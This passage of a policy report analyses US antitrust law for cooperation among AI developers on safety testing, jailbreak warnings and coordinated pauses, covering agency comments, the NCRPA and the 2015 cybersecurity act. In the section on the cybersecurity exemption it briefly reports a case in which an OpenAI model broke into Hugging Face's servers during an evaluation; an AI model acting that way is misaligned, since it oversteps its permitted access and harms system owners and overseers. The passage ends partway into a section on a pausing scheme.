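Six of the comments bear most directly on AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, devoted its whole submission to AI safety and security. ICLE and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) mainly want the old safety zones restored and extended. CCIA submitted *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) on behalf of technology and communications companies. Abbott (2026), a researcher at the Mercatus Center and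 former general counsel of the FTC, submitted *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues on behalf of startups, in which it invests.

The last column of the table applies each proposal to a joint safety-testing venture by developers A, B and C, which together hold 80% of the illustrative market.

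| Comment | Protection requested | Main limits | Would it cover A, B and C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Safe harbors for both AI safety and AI security work, and an update of the 2014 cybersecurity statement | Endorses Abbott's exclusions | Probably |
| ICLE | No challenge below a 20% combined share, or 25% for research; two years' grace for ventures that outgrow the limit; safe harbors for some data sharing | No agreements that are illegal per se or plainly harmful, and no disguised mergers | No, except perhaps for data sharing |
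| ITIF | The 20% zone; a presumption that research ventures are lawful if they fall short of monopoly or duopoly; a safe harbor for sharing older, aggregated data | The 20% zone covers only agreements judged under the rule of reason | Perhaps, as a research venture |
| CCIA | A presumption that research and other pre-commercial work is lawful | Limited share of research assets; open or non-exclusive membership; reasonable necessity; no coordination on prices, output or customers | Probably not |
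| Abbott | A statement that the agencies ordinarily will not challenge research and testing ventures, or standards work with objective technical and safety goals | No naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers; no unrelated restraints, unjustified exclusion or unnecessary exchange of sensitive information | Probably |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A presumption that joint evaluation and sharing of security and misuse information are lawful | No companies with market power, and no groups with a substantial share of a highly concentrated industry | No |

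The main disagreement is over whether company size should matter. ICLE cites the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that legal uncertainty keeps cooperation shallow, but its proposed share limits would do little for two such companies if they hold large market shares. CCIA and Abbott both argue that current market shares are a poor guide when the technology changes quickly. CCIA would look at research capacity instead, which the leading developers also dominate. CCIA attributes its three conditions to the 2000 guidelines, although neither of the guidelines' safety zones contained them in that form.

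Andreessen Horowitz would exclude the largest companies from the safe harbor, leaving them subject to the ordinary rule of reason. It argues that they can afford lawyers to review each project and are the most likely to use joint standards against smaller rivals. In its comment, the firm suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the results. The illustrative market scores 2,388, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines.

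That rule makes sense for protecting competition but is poor for safety, because dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the leading developers' models. The firm also has an interest in the outcome, since the startups it backs compete with those developers. Abbott's approach would be more useful for joint safety testing because it defines protection by what the companies do and sets no size limit. However, it relies on the agencies to notice when companies use safety as a pretext, a danger Abbott acknowledges.

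The Competitive Enterprise Institute asks for the broadest protection, a safe harbor that covers AI safety problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Companies already compete to make their models more accurate, so a safe harbor for reducing hallucinations could cover a good deal of ordinary product development. Protection for work on preventing bioweapons or cyberattacks would be easier to limit to safety.

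ITIF wants to restore, as a starting point, the safe harbor for information sharing from the agencies' 1996 health-care policy, but that rule fits AI badly. It protected an exchange of data if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined figures from at least five participants, with none contributing more than 25%. Those conditions make sense for hospital prices and wages, but a warning about a jailbreak is useful only if it arrives quickly, and it may come from a single company. ITIF also wants the agencies to add tiers for other harmless kinds of data, and AI safety would need one. Andreessen Horowitz comes closer to covering AI safety, with a list that includes methods of bypassing safeguards, patterns of misuse and lessons from incidents.

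None of the six would protect a naked agreement to restrict output, so the requests would help with testing and warnings much more than with a coordinated pause.

Other commenters oppose such protection or want tighter rules. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia, including those of California and New York, oppose industry-specific exceptions and automatic protection for exchanges of information that is old, aggregated or handled by an intermediary. *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*, from the advocacy group American Antitrust Institute, asks the agencies to confirm that companies cannot justify harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another. On that view, developers could not defend higher prices for AI models by arguing that their agreement made a pandemic less likely.

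### The European model

ICLE takes its 25% limit and its grace period from the European Union's block exemption for joint research and development. A block exemption is a regulation that lifts the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements for a whole category of them. The current version of this one took effect on July 1, 2023. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% and they meet the regulation's other conditions. The European Commission reasons that below this level, the benefits of joint research will generally outweigh the harm to competition.

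In the illustrative market, developers C and F together hold exactly 25%. They could qualify in Europe, but they would have fallen outside the market-share zone in the 2000 US guidelines. If successful research raised their share to 30%, the grace period would give them two years to adjust. Without that period, a venture could lose its protection because its research succeeded. ICLE argues that Europe's clearer rules may influence where companies do their research, but it gives no example of a company moving for that reason.

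A and B would exceed the European exemption's 25% limit too, so it is not a model for cooperation among the largest developers. It does offer stronger protection than new US guidelines could, because it is law and companies can rely on it in court, including against private plaintiffs. ICLE's proposal would copy the 25% figure into a statement of enforcement policy, which would not give companies that protection.

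### Asking the agencies about one project

A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter to learn whether the division currently intends to challenge its proposed conduct. The company describes the conduct before beginning it and supplies the relevant documents. The division can ask for more information or refuse to give an opinion. The request and the reply normally become public, although companies can ask the division to keep sensitive material confidential.

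The letter has no expiry date, but it reflects only the division's intention on the day it is issued, and the division can still sue later. According to its regulations, the division has never brought a criminal case over conduct it cleared this way when the company had disclosed everything at the start. The letter covers only the project described, so two developers cleared for joint testing could not rely on it if they later added an agreement on release dates.

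An FTC advisory opinion works similarly. The full commission can issue one when a proposed course of action raises a substantial or novel question or is of significant public interest, and FTC staff can advise in other cases. The commission doesn't answer hypothetical questions. It can revoke its advice, but it will not then proceed against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stopped when told to. Staff advice carries less weight because the commission can still take a different view. Neither agency's answer binds the other.

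The Justice Department gave a favorable answer in a 2020 letter about Avanci, a platform that licenses patents for 5G wireless technology. The letter, quoted in ICLE's comment, concluded that the platform was "unlikely to harm competition". One important safeguard was that patent owners could still license their patents separately. An AI testing venture could offer a similar safeguard by leaving each developer free to run its own tests, work with other partners and decide alone when to release a model.

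The agencies have some control over the speed of these procedures, which are usually criticized as too slow. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar promise for AI safety would suit a standing information-sharing program, because developers could get its rules cleared once and then send individual warnings without asking again.

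### Guidance or legislation

Some experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 panel preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One thought a business review letter "well suited to the issue." Another wanted the agencies to respond quickly to requests for letters and advisory opinions, which could reassure companies and also set limits.

Their main argument for guidance is that the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. One expert warned that Congress might write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, and that short-term politics might shape them. This is a good argument for AI, where a statutory definition of a dangerous model could be out of date within a year.

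The same flexibility makes it harder for companies to plan ahead, as the 2024 withdrawal showed. Even one of the experts who preferred a letter wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". The panel is a limited guide to expert opinion because the Chamber published the answers without names and doesn't say how many people responded.

Guidance also leaves private plaintiffs and states free to sue, even over a project that both agencies have approved. Twelve state attorneys general told the agencies in their comment that they oppose special treatment for particular industries, so this risk is more than theoretical.

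The agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court, either. One of the experts objected to any approach that would have the agencies weigh lost competition against safety, partly because *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out. Guidance can explain why a joint bioweapons test is already lawful. If a court would treat a coordinated pause as an illegal output restriction, only Congress could reliably protect the pause.

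For joint testing and technical warnings, guidance is probably the better first step. The legal risk is already low, and the companies say they lack a clear statement to show their lawyers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), an earlier survey of the panel, one expert who wanted the safe harbors restored said it was "very helpful in counseling clients to have bright lines to cite".

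## The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Companies that do research together can already rely on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a statute that the antitrust agencies cannot withdraw. It guarantees joint ventures rule-of-reason treatment and lets them reduce the damages they might owe by notifying the agencies. It has no market-share limit, so even the largest AI developers can use it. But it protects only work done under a contract and does not cover agreements to hold back a product.

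### Why Congress passed the Act

Congress passed the first version of the Act in October 1984. Its supporters argued that companies' fear of lawsuits and of the per se rule was holding back American technology, according to a legal history that Felstead quotes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*, supporters of joint ventures say these ventures allow work that is too expensive for one company, while opponents say they weaken the competition that innovation depends on.

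In the findings of the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, Congress wrote that companies may have been wrong to see antitrust law as a barrier to useful cooperation, and that clarifying the law would help. The amendments extended the Act from research to joint production and gave it its current name. In 2004, Congress extended it again to cover organizations that write technical standards.

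### What the Act protects

The current text, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, defines a joint venture by its purpose. Two or more companies can form one to do research, test engineering techniques, experiment with prototypes, make a product or service, or exchange research information. They don't have to set up a new company, but the guarantee covers only people "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture". Felstead points out that the definition seems broad enough to include cooperation without a contract, so the guarantee is narrower than the definition.

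Courts cannot treat the protected conduct as illegal per se under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. They must consider its effects on competition, including competition in research, and consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. AI developers could therefore argue that the market includes Chinese laboratories. The Act also covers the ban on unfair methods of competition in Section 5 of the FTC Act, so the FTC must apply the same standard.

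In an ordinary antitrust case, only a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees. The Act also lets a winning defendant recover them if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This discourages nuisance suits, but developers who defeated a weak claim brought in good faith would still pay their own lawyers.

The rule of reason and the fee provisions apply automatically, as the Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a chapter for its staff, explains. The limit on damages requires a filing:

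1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the venture tells the Justice Department and the FTC who its members are and describes its nature and objectives.
2. The department publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, naming the members and describing the work in general terms. Everything else in the filing stays confidential.
3. The limit takes effect when the notice appears, or after 30 days if the department is late.
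4. The venture files again within 90 days if its membership changes, and it must also disclose new activities that it wants the limit to cover.

After that, plaintiffs who sue over conduct described in the filing can recover only their actual losses, plus legal costs and interest. The interest normally runs from the date of the injury, which slightly reduces the developers' saving. On a $100 million loss, five years of interest at 4% would add roughly $20 million, so the developers would owe about $120 million before legal costs, instead of $300 million.

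Filing does not mean the department has approved the venture. The department's staff read each notification for signs of an antitrust problem and can open an inquiry, but they publish the notice either way.

### What the Act excludes

Congress excluded certain activities from the Act's definition of a joint venture. Excluded activities lose the Act's protection and fall under ordinary antitrust law, but they are not automatically illegal.

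Competitors can exchange information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution only if the exchange is "reasonably required" to carry out the venture's purpose. The same test applies to information about what members produce outside the venture. The Act does not define "reasonably required", so a court would have to decide case by case.

Members can restrict one another's outside research only where this is reasonably required to prevent misuse of proprietary information or the venture's results. The Act has no similar allowance for dividing markets, and it does not protect agreements about what members produce outside the venture. It also excludes agreements about how members market or supply products, except for agreements to share the venture's output among themselves or license its intellectual property.

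### A joint testing venture under the Act

Suppose developers A, B and C, which together hold 80% of the illustrative market, sign a contract to build tests for dangerous capabilities. They will run the tests on one another's unreleased models. Their combined share does not affect whether the Act applies.

| Activity | Does the Act protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the tests | Yes | It is research and the development of testing techniques |
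| Running them on unreleased models | Very probably | It is systematic study and experimental testing |
| Exchanging results and test methods | Yes | It is an exchange of research information |
| Sharing computing costs to divide the bill | Probably | The venture needs the figures to divide the bill |
| Sharing planned prices for the models | No | The tests do not require them |
| Promising not to copy a partner's unreleased model | Probably | The promise protects proprietary information |
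| Promising to delay a release | No | It restricts how members supply their own products |

Release dates are harder to classify. The testers may need to know which week B's model will be ready, but they don't need B's launch plan. The venture would have a better claim to protection if it gave the date only to the staff who schedule the tests.

To limit damages, the three developers would send the agencies a letter with their names and addresses and a description of the testing program. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* also calls for a draft of the public notice and the name of someone authorized to approve it. The developers would not have to disclose their test questions or results, but their description would have to be broad enough to cover the whole program, because the limit on damages applies only to conduct within the scope of the notification. If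 they later began sharing reports of safety incidents, they might need to file again.

Selling the tests to other companies could make the venture a producer of a service. It would then have to disclose who controls each member and what country they come from. The limit on damages would apply to production only if the main production facilities were in the United States and any foreign owners came from countries that give American companies equal antitrust treatment in such ventures. The Department of Justice says most countries qualify.

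Suppose a researcher at A calls a friend at C about a new jailbreak. The Act applies if the companies' contract provides for such warnings, because the call is then part of carrying it out, but not if they have no contract or one that covers only scheduled tests. An oral agreement might not give full protection, because the filing procedure assumes a written one. Without the Act, the call would probably still be lawful, but the companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law. They could avoid most of this problem by providing for urgent warnings in a written contract.

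### AI groups that have filed

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, filed under the Act in September 2020. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and Baidu among its members. The planned work included joint research on the "measurement and validation of machine learning".

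The consortium now runs safety and security tests called AILuminate, which cover 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 models tested. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have taken part in the working group behind the tests. Rival developers have therefore helped to build shared safety tests through a consortium that uses the Act. The example of A, B and C is more sensitive, because the three developers would exchange private information about unreleased models, while MLCommons has open membership and says it aims to publish its research.

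Keeping the protection requires regular filings. In January 2026, MLCommons reported 18 new members, 13 of them individuals, and two departures. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) appeared 56 days later, after the 30-day deadline, but under the Act the delay does not postpone the protection beyond 30 days.

The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2022) records that another group, the AI Infrastructure Alliance, filed to promote standards for AI and machine learning. Such filings are routine. The Federal Register (2026) listed at least nine notices of changes to ventures and standards bodies in its February 23 issue alone.

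The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have filed. This is odd if its members fear triple damages, because filing could reduce them. They may think their information sharing does not fit the Act, or they may not want to invite the agencies' attention. The 90-day filing deadline for the agreement they announced in March 2025 has also long passed, although a new written agreement would presumably start a new 90-day period.

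### Protection for standards bodies

Developers could also create common safety tests through a standards organization. According to the Department of Justice in 2004, Congress had found that the threat of triple damages was pushing these organizations to restrict their work. The *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* therefore gave them the rule-of-reason guarantee and access to the limit on damages. IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, filed in September 2004, three days before the deadline for work already under way.

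The protection covers both writing a voluntary standard and checking whether products meet it. It does not cover price agreements, market division or unnecessary exchanges of commercial information. To qualify, an organization must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process, and it must make decisions by consensus. A body controlled by a few frontier developers would have trouble showing a balance of interests.

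NSS Labs, which tests security software, brought antitrust claims against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and two of its members, Symantec and ESET. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019 to stress that standards bodies must follow the required procedures, especially those ensuring a balance of interests, to benefit from the Act. The court dismissed the claims in August 2019, according to CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2019).

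The Act protects a properly run standards body but not the developers that take part in it. If A, B and C used a standards body to impose an unlawful test that kept a startup out of the market, the startup could still seek triple damages from them. Felstead suggests exploring whether an independent auditor that tests several developers' models could count as a standards body. That might help the auditor, but it would not protect an agreement among the developers to stop work when the auditor told them to. A joint venture offers A, B and C better protection.

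### Adding a clause to delay release

Suppose A, B and C add a clause to their testing contract requiring all three to hold back comparable models for three months if one member's model fails. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of members' products, and neither exception applies, because the venture did not produce the models and the clause is not a license. The developers could not avoid the exclusion by proving that the delay was reasonably required for safety, because this exclusion contains no such test.

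The Act would not protect a promise to stop training either. If training counts as production, the Act excludes restrictions on production outside the venture. If it counts as research, members can restrict it only to protect proprietary information and the venture's results, not to prevent a catastrophe.

The tests would probably keep their protection, because the Act excludes particular activities, not the whole venture. Ordinary antitrust law would apply to the delay, and a court might find it unlawful as an output restriction.

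### Felstead's proposed amendment

Felstead proposes an exception for safety-driven pauses. It would cover output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, if the developers agreed on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. In his March 2026 article, he again limits the exception to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability.

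The amendment would move a pause from the per se rule to the rule of reason, but the Act directs courts to consider factors "affecting competition", and a lower risk of catastrophe may not count as one. To protect a pause reliably, Congress would also have to tell courts how to weigh safety.

To permit a pause, Congress would need to amend three separate exclusions in the Act, which cover supply, production and outside research. Amending only some of them could let developers delay a release but not stop training. Congress would also have to decide who reviews a pause, what evidence is enough to justify it and how long it can last. Felstead leaves these questions open and presents his proposals as starting points. He also acknowledges that gridlock in Congress makes any new legislation difficult.

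A broader objection is that the amendment would work against Congress's purpose in passing the Act, which was to promote innovation. The exclusions help explain why Congress could protect research ventures of any size without giving them control over their members' products. An exception for pauses would let the companies with most of the market agree to slow down. If they could choose their own triggers, they might call a pause when a smaller rival in the venture was about to overtake them. Independent testing and a short fixed limit would reduce this risk, but the reviewer would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a pretext.

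Felstead's approach has an advantage over a full exemption because customers and rivals could still sue over a pause that harmed them. For the same reason, it might not reassure developers.

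## The cybersecurity information-sharing exemption of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they warn one another about cyberattacks, even if they have no contract. This exemption is the closest precedent for an AI safe harbor. It already covers some AI security work but not most safety testing, and it expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

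### The 2014 policy statement

Before 2014, businesses named antitrust law as one of several legal risks that discouraged them from sharing information about cyber threats. On April 10, 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission responded with their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They also noted that much of this sharing was already taking place, so fear of antitrust law had not stopped it altogether.

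The agencies said they would normally apply the rule of reason and consider three things:

- **Purpose:** companies almost always share threat information to protect their networks, which counts in their favor.
- **Type of information:** most of it is technical. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a piece of malware, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. It differs greatly from a price or a business plan.
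- **Effect on competition:** exchanging such data seems unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation.

The agencies relied heavily on a precedent from October 2000, when the Justice Department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the energy industry, to exchange security practices and information about vulnerabilities. The exchange could later expand to include live data on attacks. The department was satisfied because the participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. In 1998 it had also cleared two exchanges about fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, but it warned one of the groups not to use the project to share prices or divide up business.

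Bill Baer, then head of the department's Antitrust Division, called the legality of properly designed sharing an "antitrust no-brainer", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ (Department of Justice) and FTC (Federal Trade Commission) Opine* (2014). The statement itself was more cautious, calling the analysis "intensely fact-driven" and warning that companies could still face antitrust problems if they used an exchange as a cover for fixing prices.

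### Why Congress legislated anyway

President Obama signed the act on December 18, 2015, 20 months after the agencies issued their statement. Just Security argues that legislation was needed because the statement left too much uncertainty and could not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state claims.

Antitrust was only part of what companies wanted fixed. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the agencies' statement gave no protection from liability, and that companies had supported legislation largely to get that protection. The statement also left them exposed under privacy laws, as Braverman (2014) pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. Data about an attack may include customers' emails or network addresses.

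The campaign for a statute also began before the 2014 statement. The White House had proposed measures to encourage sharing in 2011, according to the law firm Hunton. Congress might well have passed a law even if the statement had resolved every company's antitrust worries. The law's passage after the statement therefore doesn't show that antitrust guidance had failed, or that guidance on AI safety would fail.

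### What the exemption covers

The antitrust clause, published in the U.S. Code on GovInfo, protects two or more "private entities" that exchange certain information or help each other for cybersecurity purposes. The term includes companies, nonprofits and individuals, but not foreign governments or bodies they control. The act has no market-share limit, so AI developers of any size can use the exemption, and they don't have to join an organization or notify an agency.

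The clause covers three things:

- **Cyber threat indicators:** information that describes or identifies a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, or the harm an attack has caused.
- **Defensive measures:** techniques, devices or procedures that detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability.
- **Assistance:** help with preventing, investigating or limiting the effects of a threat. The 2014 statement dealt only with sharing information, so this part goes further.

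All three depend on the definition of a cybersecurity threat. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) summarizes it as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. The definition excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms of use. Before sharing an indicator, companies must remove any personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

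Under a separate section, the act does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive plans. If companies do any of these things during a cybersecurity exchange, ordinary antitrust law applies.

The 2015 act's definition of "antitrust laws" includes the ban on unfair methods of competition in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the usual definition omits. The FTC therefore cannot use that ban against protected sharing. The definition also includes state antitrust laws, but only insofar as they are consistent with the federal ones. A state might argue that its stricter law falls outside the definition, but it would probably lose because another clause overrides state laws that restrict sharing the act authorizes.

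This makes the clause a full exemption. Just Security concedes that the clause may not have changed much about what was legal but argues that it made the law far clearer.

### Evidence on its effects

Government reviews of the act are broadly favorable. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, found that policies and actions under the act had "positively contributed" to information sharing between federal agencies and others. The inspectors general of seven federal agencies found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024.

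*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, provides the most detailed figures. They cover Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal system for exchanging threat data.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
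| 2017 | 1.7 million | 155 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The antitrust exemption remained in force and unchanged throughout these years, so it cannot explain the swings. The inspector general traced much of the 2022 drop to one federal participant that stopped sharing, and most of the 2024 recovery to one private company, which supplied 89% of the data in the system's public collection. An earlier joint report by the inspectors general attributed slow sharing to long-standing policy and technical problems, according to CyberScoop.

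The figures are also a poor measure of the antitrust exemption, because they count data passing through a government system, while the exemption matters most when competitors talk directly to each other. Neither GAO nor the DHS inspector general separates the antitrust clause from the act's other protections, which include limits on liability, confidentiality for information given to the government, and protection of legal privilege. Any of these provisions could have reassured a company that began sharing after 2015.

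The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, says organizations have shared more information over the past decade and have often relied on the act. It credits the act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that attacked US telecommunications networks. But Wiley discusses the act's protections together and does not estimate how much companies would have shared without them.

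The act lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and again for a few days in early 2026, which gave the best chance to see its effect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

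This suggests that legal protection matters more for starting an exchange than for keeping one going. But the lapses were a weak test of the antitrust clause. They were short, every other protection lapsed with it, and companies could expect Congress to restore the law. The agencies' 2014 policy statement, which assured companies that legitimate sharing was lawful, also remained in force.

### Temporary renewals

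Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and it has struggled to renew it since the original expiry date:

1. The act lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress later extended it to January 30, 2026 without changing its substance, as Inside Privacy reported.
2. It lapsed again on January 30. On February 3, President Trump signed a bill that extended it to September 30, 2026. Wiley says this renewal also applied retroactively to the first lapse.
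3. A stopgap funding law then moved the expiry date to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

A House bill introduced on December 8 to fund the government until March 19 would also extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If the act expires, it will still protect information shared while it was in force, but not information shared afterward.

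Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for the act, has blocked a long renewal over an issue largely unrelated to antitrust. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the act through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The chances of a long extension may improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace Paul as chair, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

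A statute is usually more durable than agency guidance, but an expiry date can make it less so. The 2014 statement has remained in effect through three expiry dates for the act that was meant to improve on it. An AI exemption with a similar time limit could also become a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes.

### Which AI risks fit the existing text

AI models run on computers, so the act already applies to some of the information developers want to share. The table shows how the act's definitions apply to examples of AI safety and security work. No court appears to have ruled on any of these examples.

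| What the developers share or agree | Does the exemption cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How intruders stole a model | Yes | The theft breached the confidentiality of stored information |
| A jailbreak that exposes another customer's data | Very probably | It defeats a security control and reveals private information |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Uncertain | It defeats a safeguard, but may not harm the computer system |
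| A flaw that a model found in widely used software | Yes | The flaw is a security vulnerability |
| A test showing that an unreleased model is good at finding such flaws | Probably not | It describes an ability, not a particular threat or vulnerability |
| A test showing that an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon | No | It involves no threat to a computer system |
| Technical signs of a distillation campaign | Uncertain | The campaign may involve unauthorized access, or only a breach of terms of use |
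| An agreement to block the same customers | No | The act does not permit boycotts |
| An agreement to delay a release | No | The exemption covers information and assistance, not limits on products |

If a researcher at developer A calls a friend at developer C to describe how intruders copied one of A's models, the exemption protects that conversation even without a contract between the companies. It does not protect any part of the call about what A's next model did in a biology test.

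The exemption can cover some information from a model evaluation but not all of it. Just Security mentions a case in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Details of the break-in would probably count as a threat indicator because it affected a real computer system. A test result showing only that a model would attempt such a break-in probably would not.

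The exemption is hardest to apply to distillation. Just Security says Chinese developers use deceptive techniques to get access to US models, which makes their campaigns look more like intrusions than ordinary breaches of terms of use. The act's exception for consumer terms may also not cover business contracts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that companies can match without reading the originals). But a list of suspicious accounts could include genuine customers, and the act does not permit companies to exchange customer lists, so network data and hashed prompts would be safer to share.

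Daniel thinks the 2015 act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still add distillation attacks. Just Security says the act does not cover the current set of AI risks. Daniel's view is more convincing for attacks on AI systems, while Just Security's is more convincing for dangers from the models themselves.

### How far the precedent extends

The complaint about AI closely resembles the earlier one about cybersecurity. In both cases, lawyers advise caution, the agencies probably do not object to most technical sharing, and a delayed warning can leave other companies exposed. The 2015 act is therefore a good model for exempting warnings about theft and jailbreaks.

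Model evaluations are more sensitive than malware signatures, which mostly describe an attacker's tools. Test results for a competitor's unreleased model may show how capable the model is, where it is weak and how close it is to release. Companies in a joint testing program could not easily accept the ban on discussing future product innovation that reassured the Justice Department in 2000, and the 2015 act does not permit companies to exchange future competitive plans.

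The difference is one of degree, since a report of a software vulnerability can also embarrass a company and help its rivals win customers. Developers can make an evaluation less revealing by sharing the test questions without the scores, or by reporting only that a model crossed an agreed danger level. A safe harbor for evaluations could require such precautions, which were less necessary in the 2015 act.

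Companies that share information about cyber threats also face common attackers from outside the group. In AI safety testing, the danger may come from a participant's own product, so reporting it could damage that company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. An antitrust exemption would not remove these reasons to withhold findings.

The 2015 act protects companies that help one another defend their systems, but it has never allowed them to agree to sell less or release later. It is therefore not a precedent for a coordinated pause. The 2026 bill modeled on it would protect some coordinated delays, so its supporters need to justify that protection on other grounds.

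Daniel wants Congress to renew the current act for a few years while it works out how to update the law for AI. Extending the act to cover distillation would be a fairly small change, since it already covers many kinds of unauthorized access. Extending it to cover dangerous abilities found in testing would be a much larger change, because the act's definitions all depend on a threat to a computer system or a flaw in one.

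## Agreements to pause development when a model proves dangerous

A coordinated pause is an agreement among developers to stop or delay training or release when a specified danger appears. It carries more antitrust risk than joint testing or shared warnings because the companies agree to hold back products they would otherwise compete to sell. The research statute and the cybersecurity exemption do not protect such an agreement, so developers who want to pause together have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, where the Supreme Court's main precedent on safety as a defense is against them.

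### Why a developer might not pause alone

Suppose developers A and B both find signs that their next models could help someone build a biological weapon. Each can pause or continue. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company in made-up units, counting its profits and any harm a disaster would do to the company itself.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
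| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A does better by continuing, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B continues, A still does better by continuing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had paused.

A contract can change this result. If it imposes a 2-unit fine on any company that continues, A gets only 2 units by continuing while B pauses, so A does better to pause as well. But the fine works only if someone notices the breach. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the expected fine is 1 unit, which only cancels the gain from cheating.

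Some developers may need less persuasion. If A fears a disaster so much that continuing alone is worth 2 to it instead of 4, it will pause as long as it is sure that B will too. Anthropic has described its position in roughly these terms. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

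Public appeals have not solved the problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. By September 2026, AI executives increasingly believed they were in a race they could not safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

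The same table could describe a price-fixing cartel. Two companies that agree to keep prices high both gain, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The table lists only the companies' payoffs, so it cannot show whether they gain from a pause by avoiding a disaster or by charging customers more for older models.

### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for coordinated pausing. Felstead sets out its five steps:

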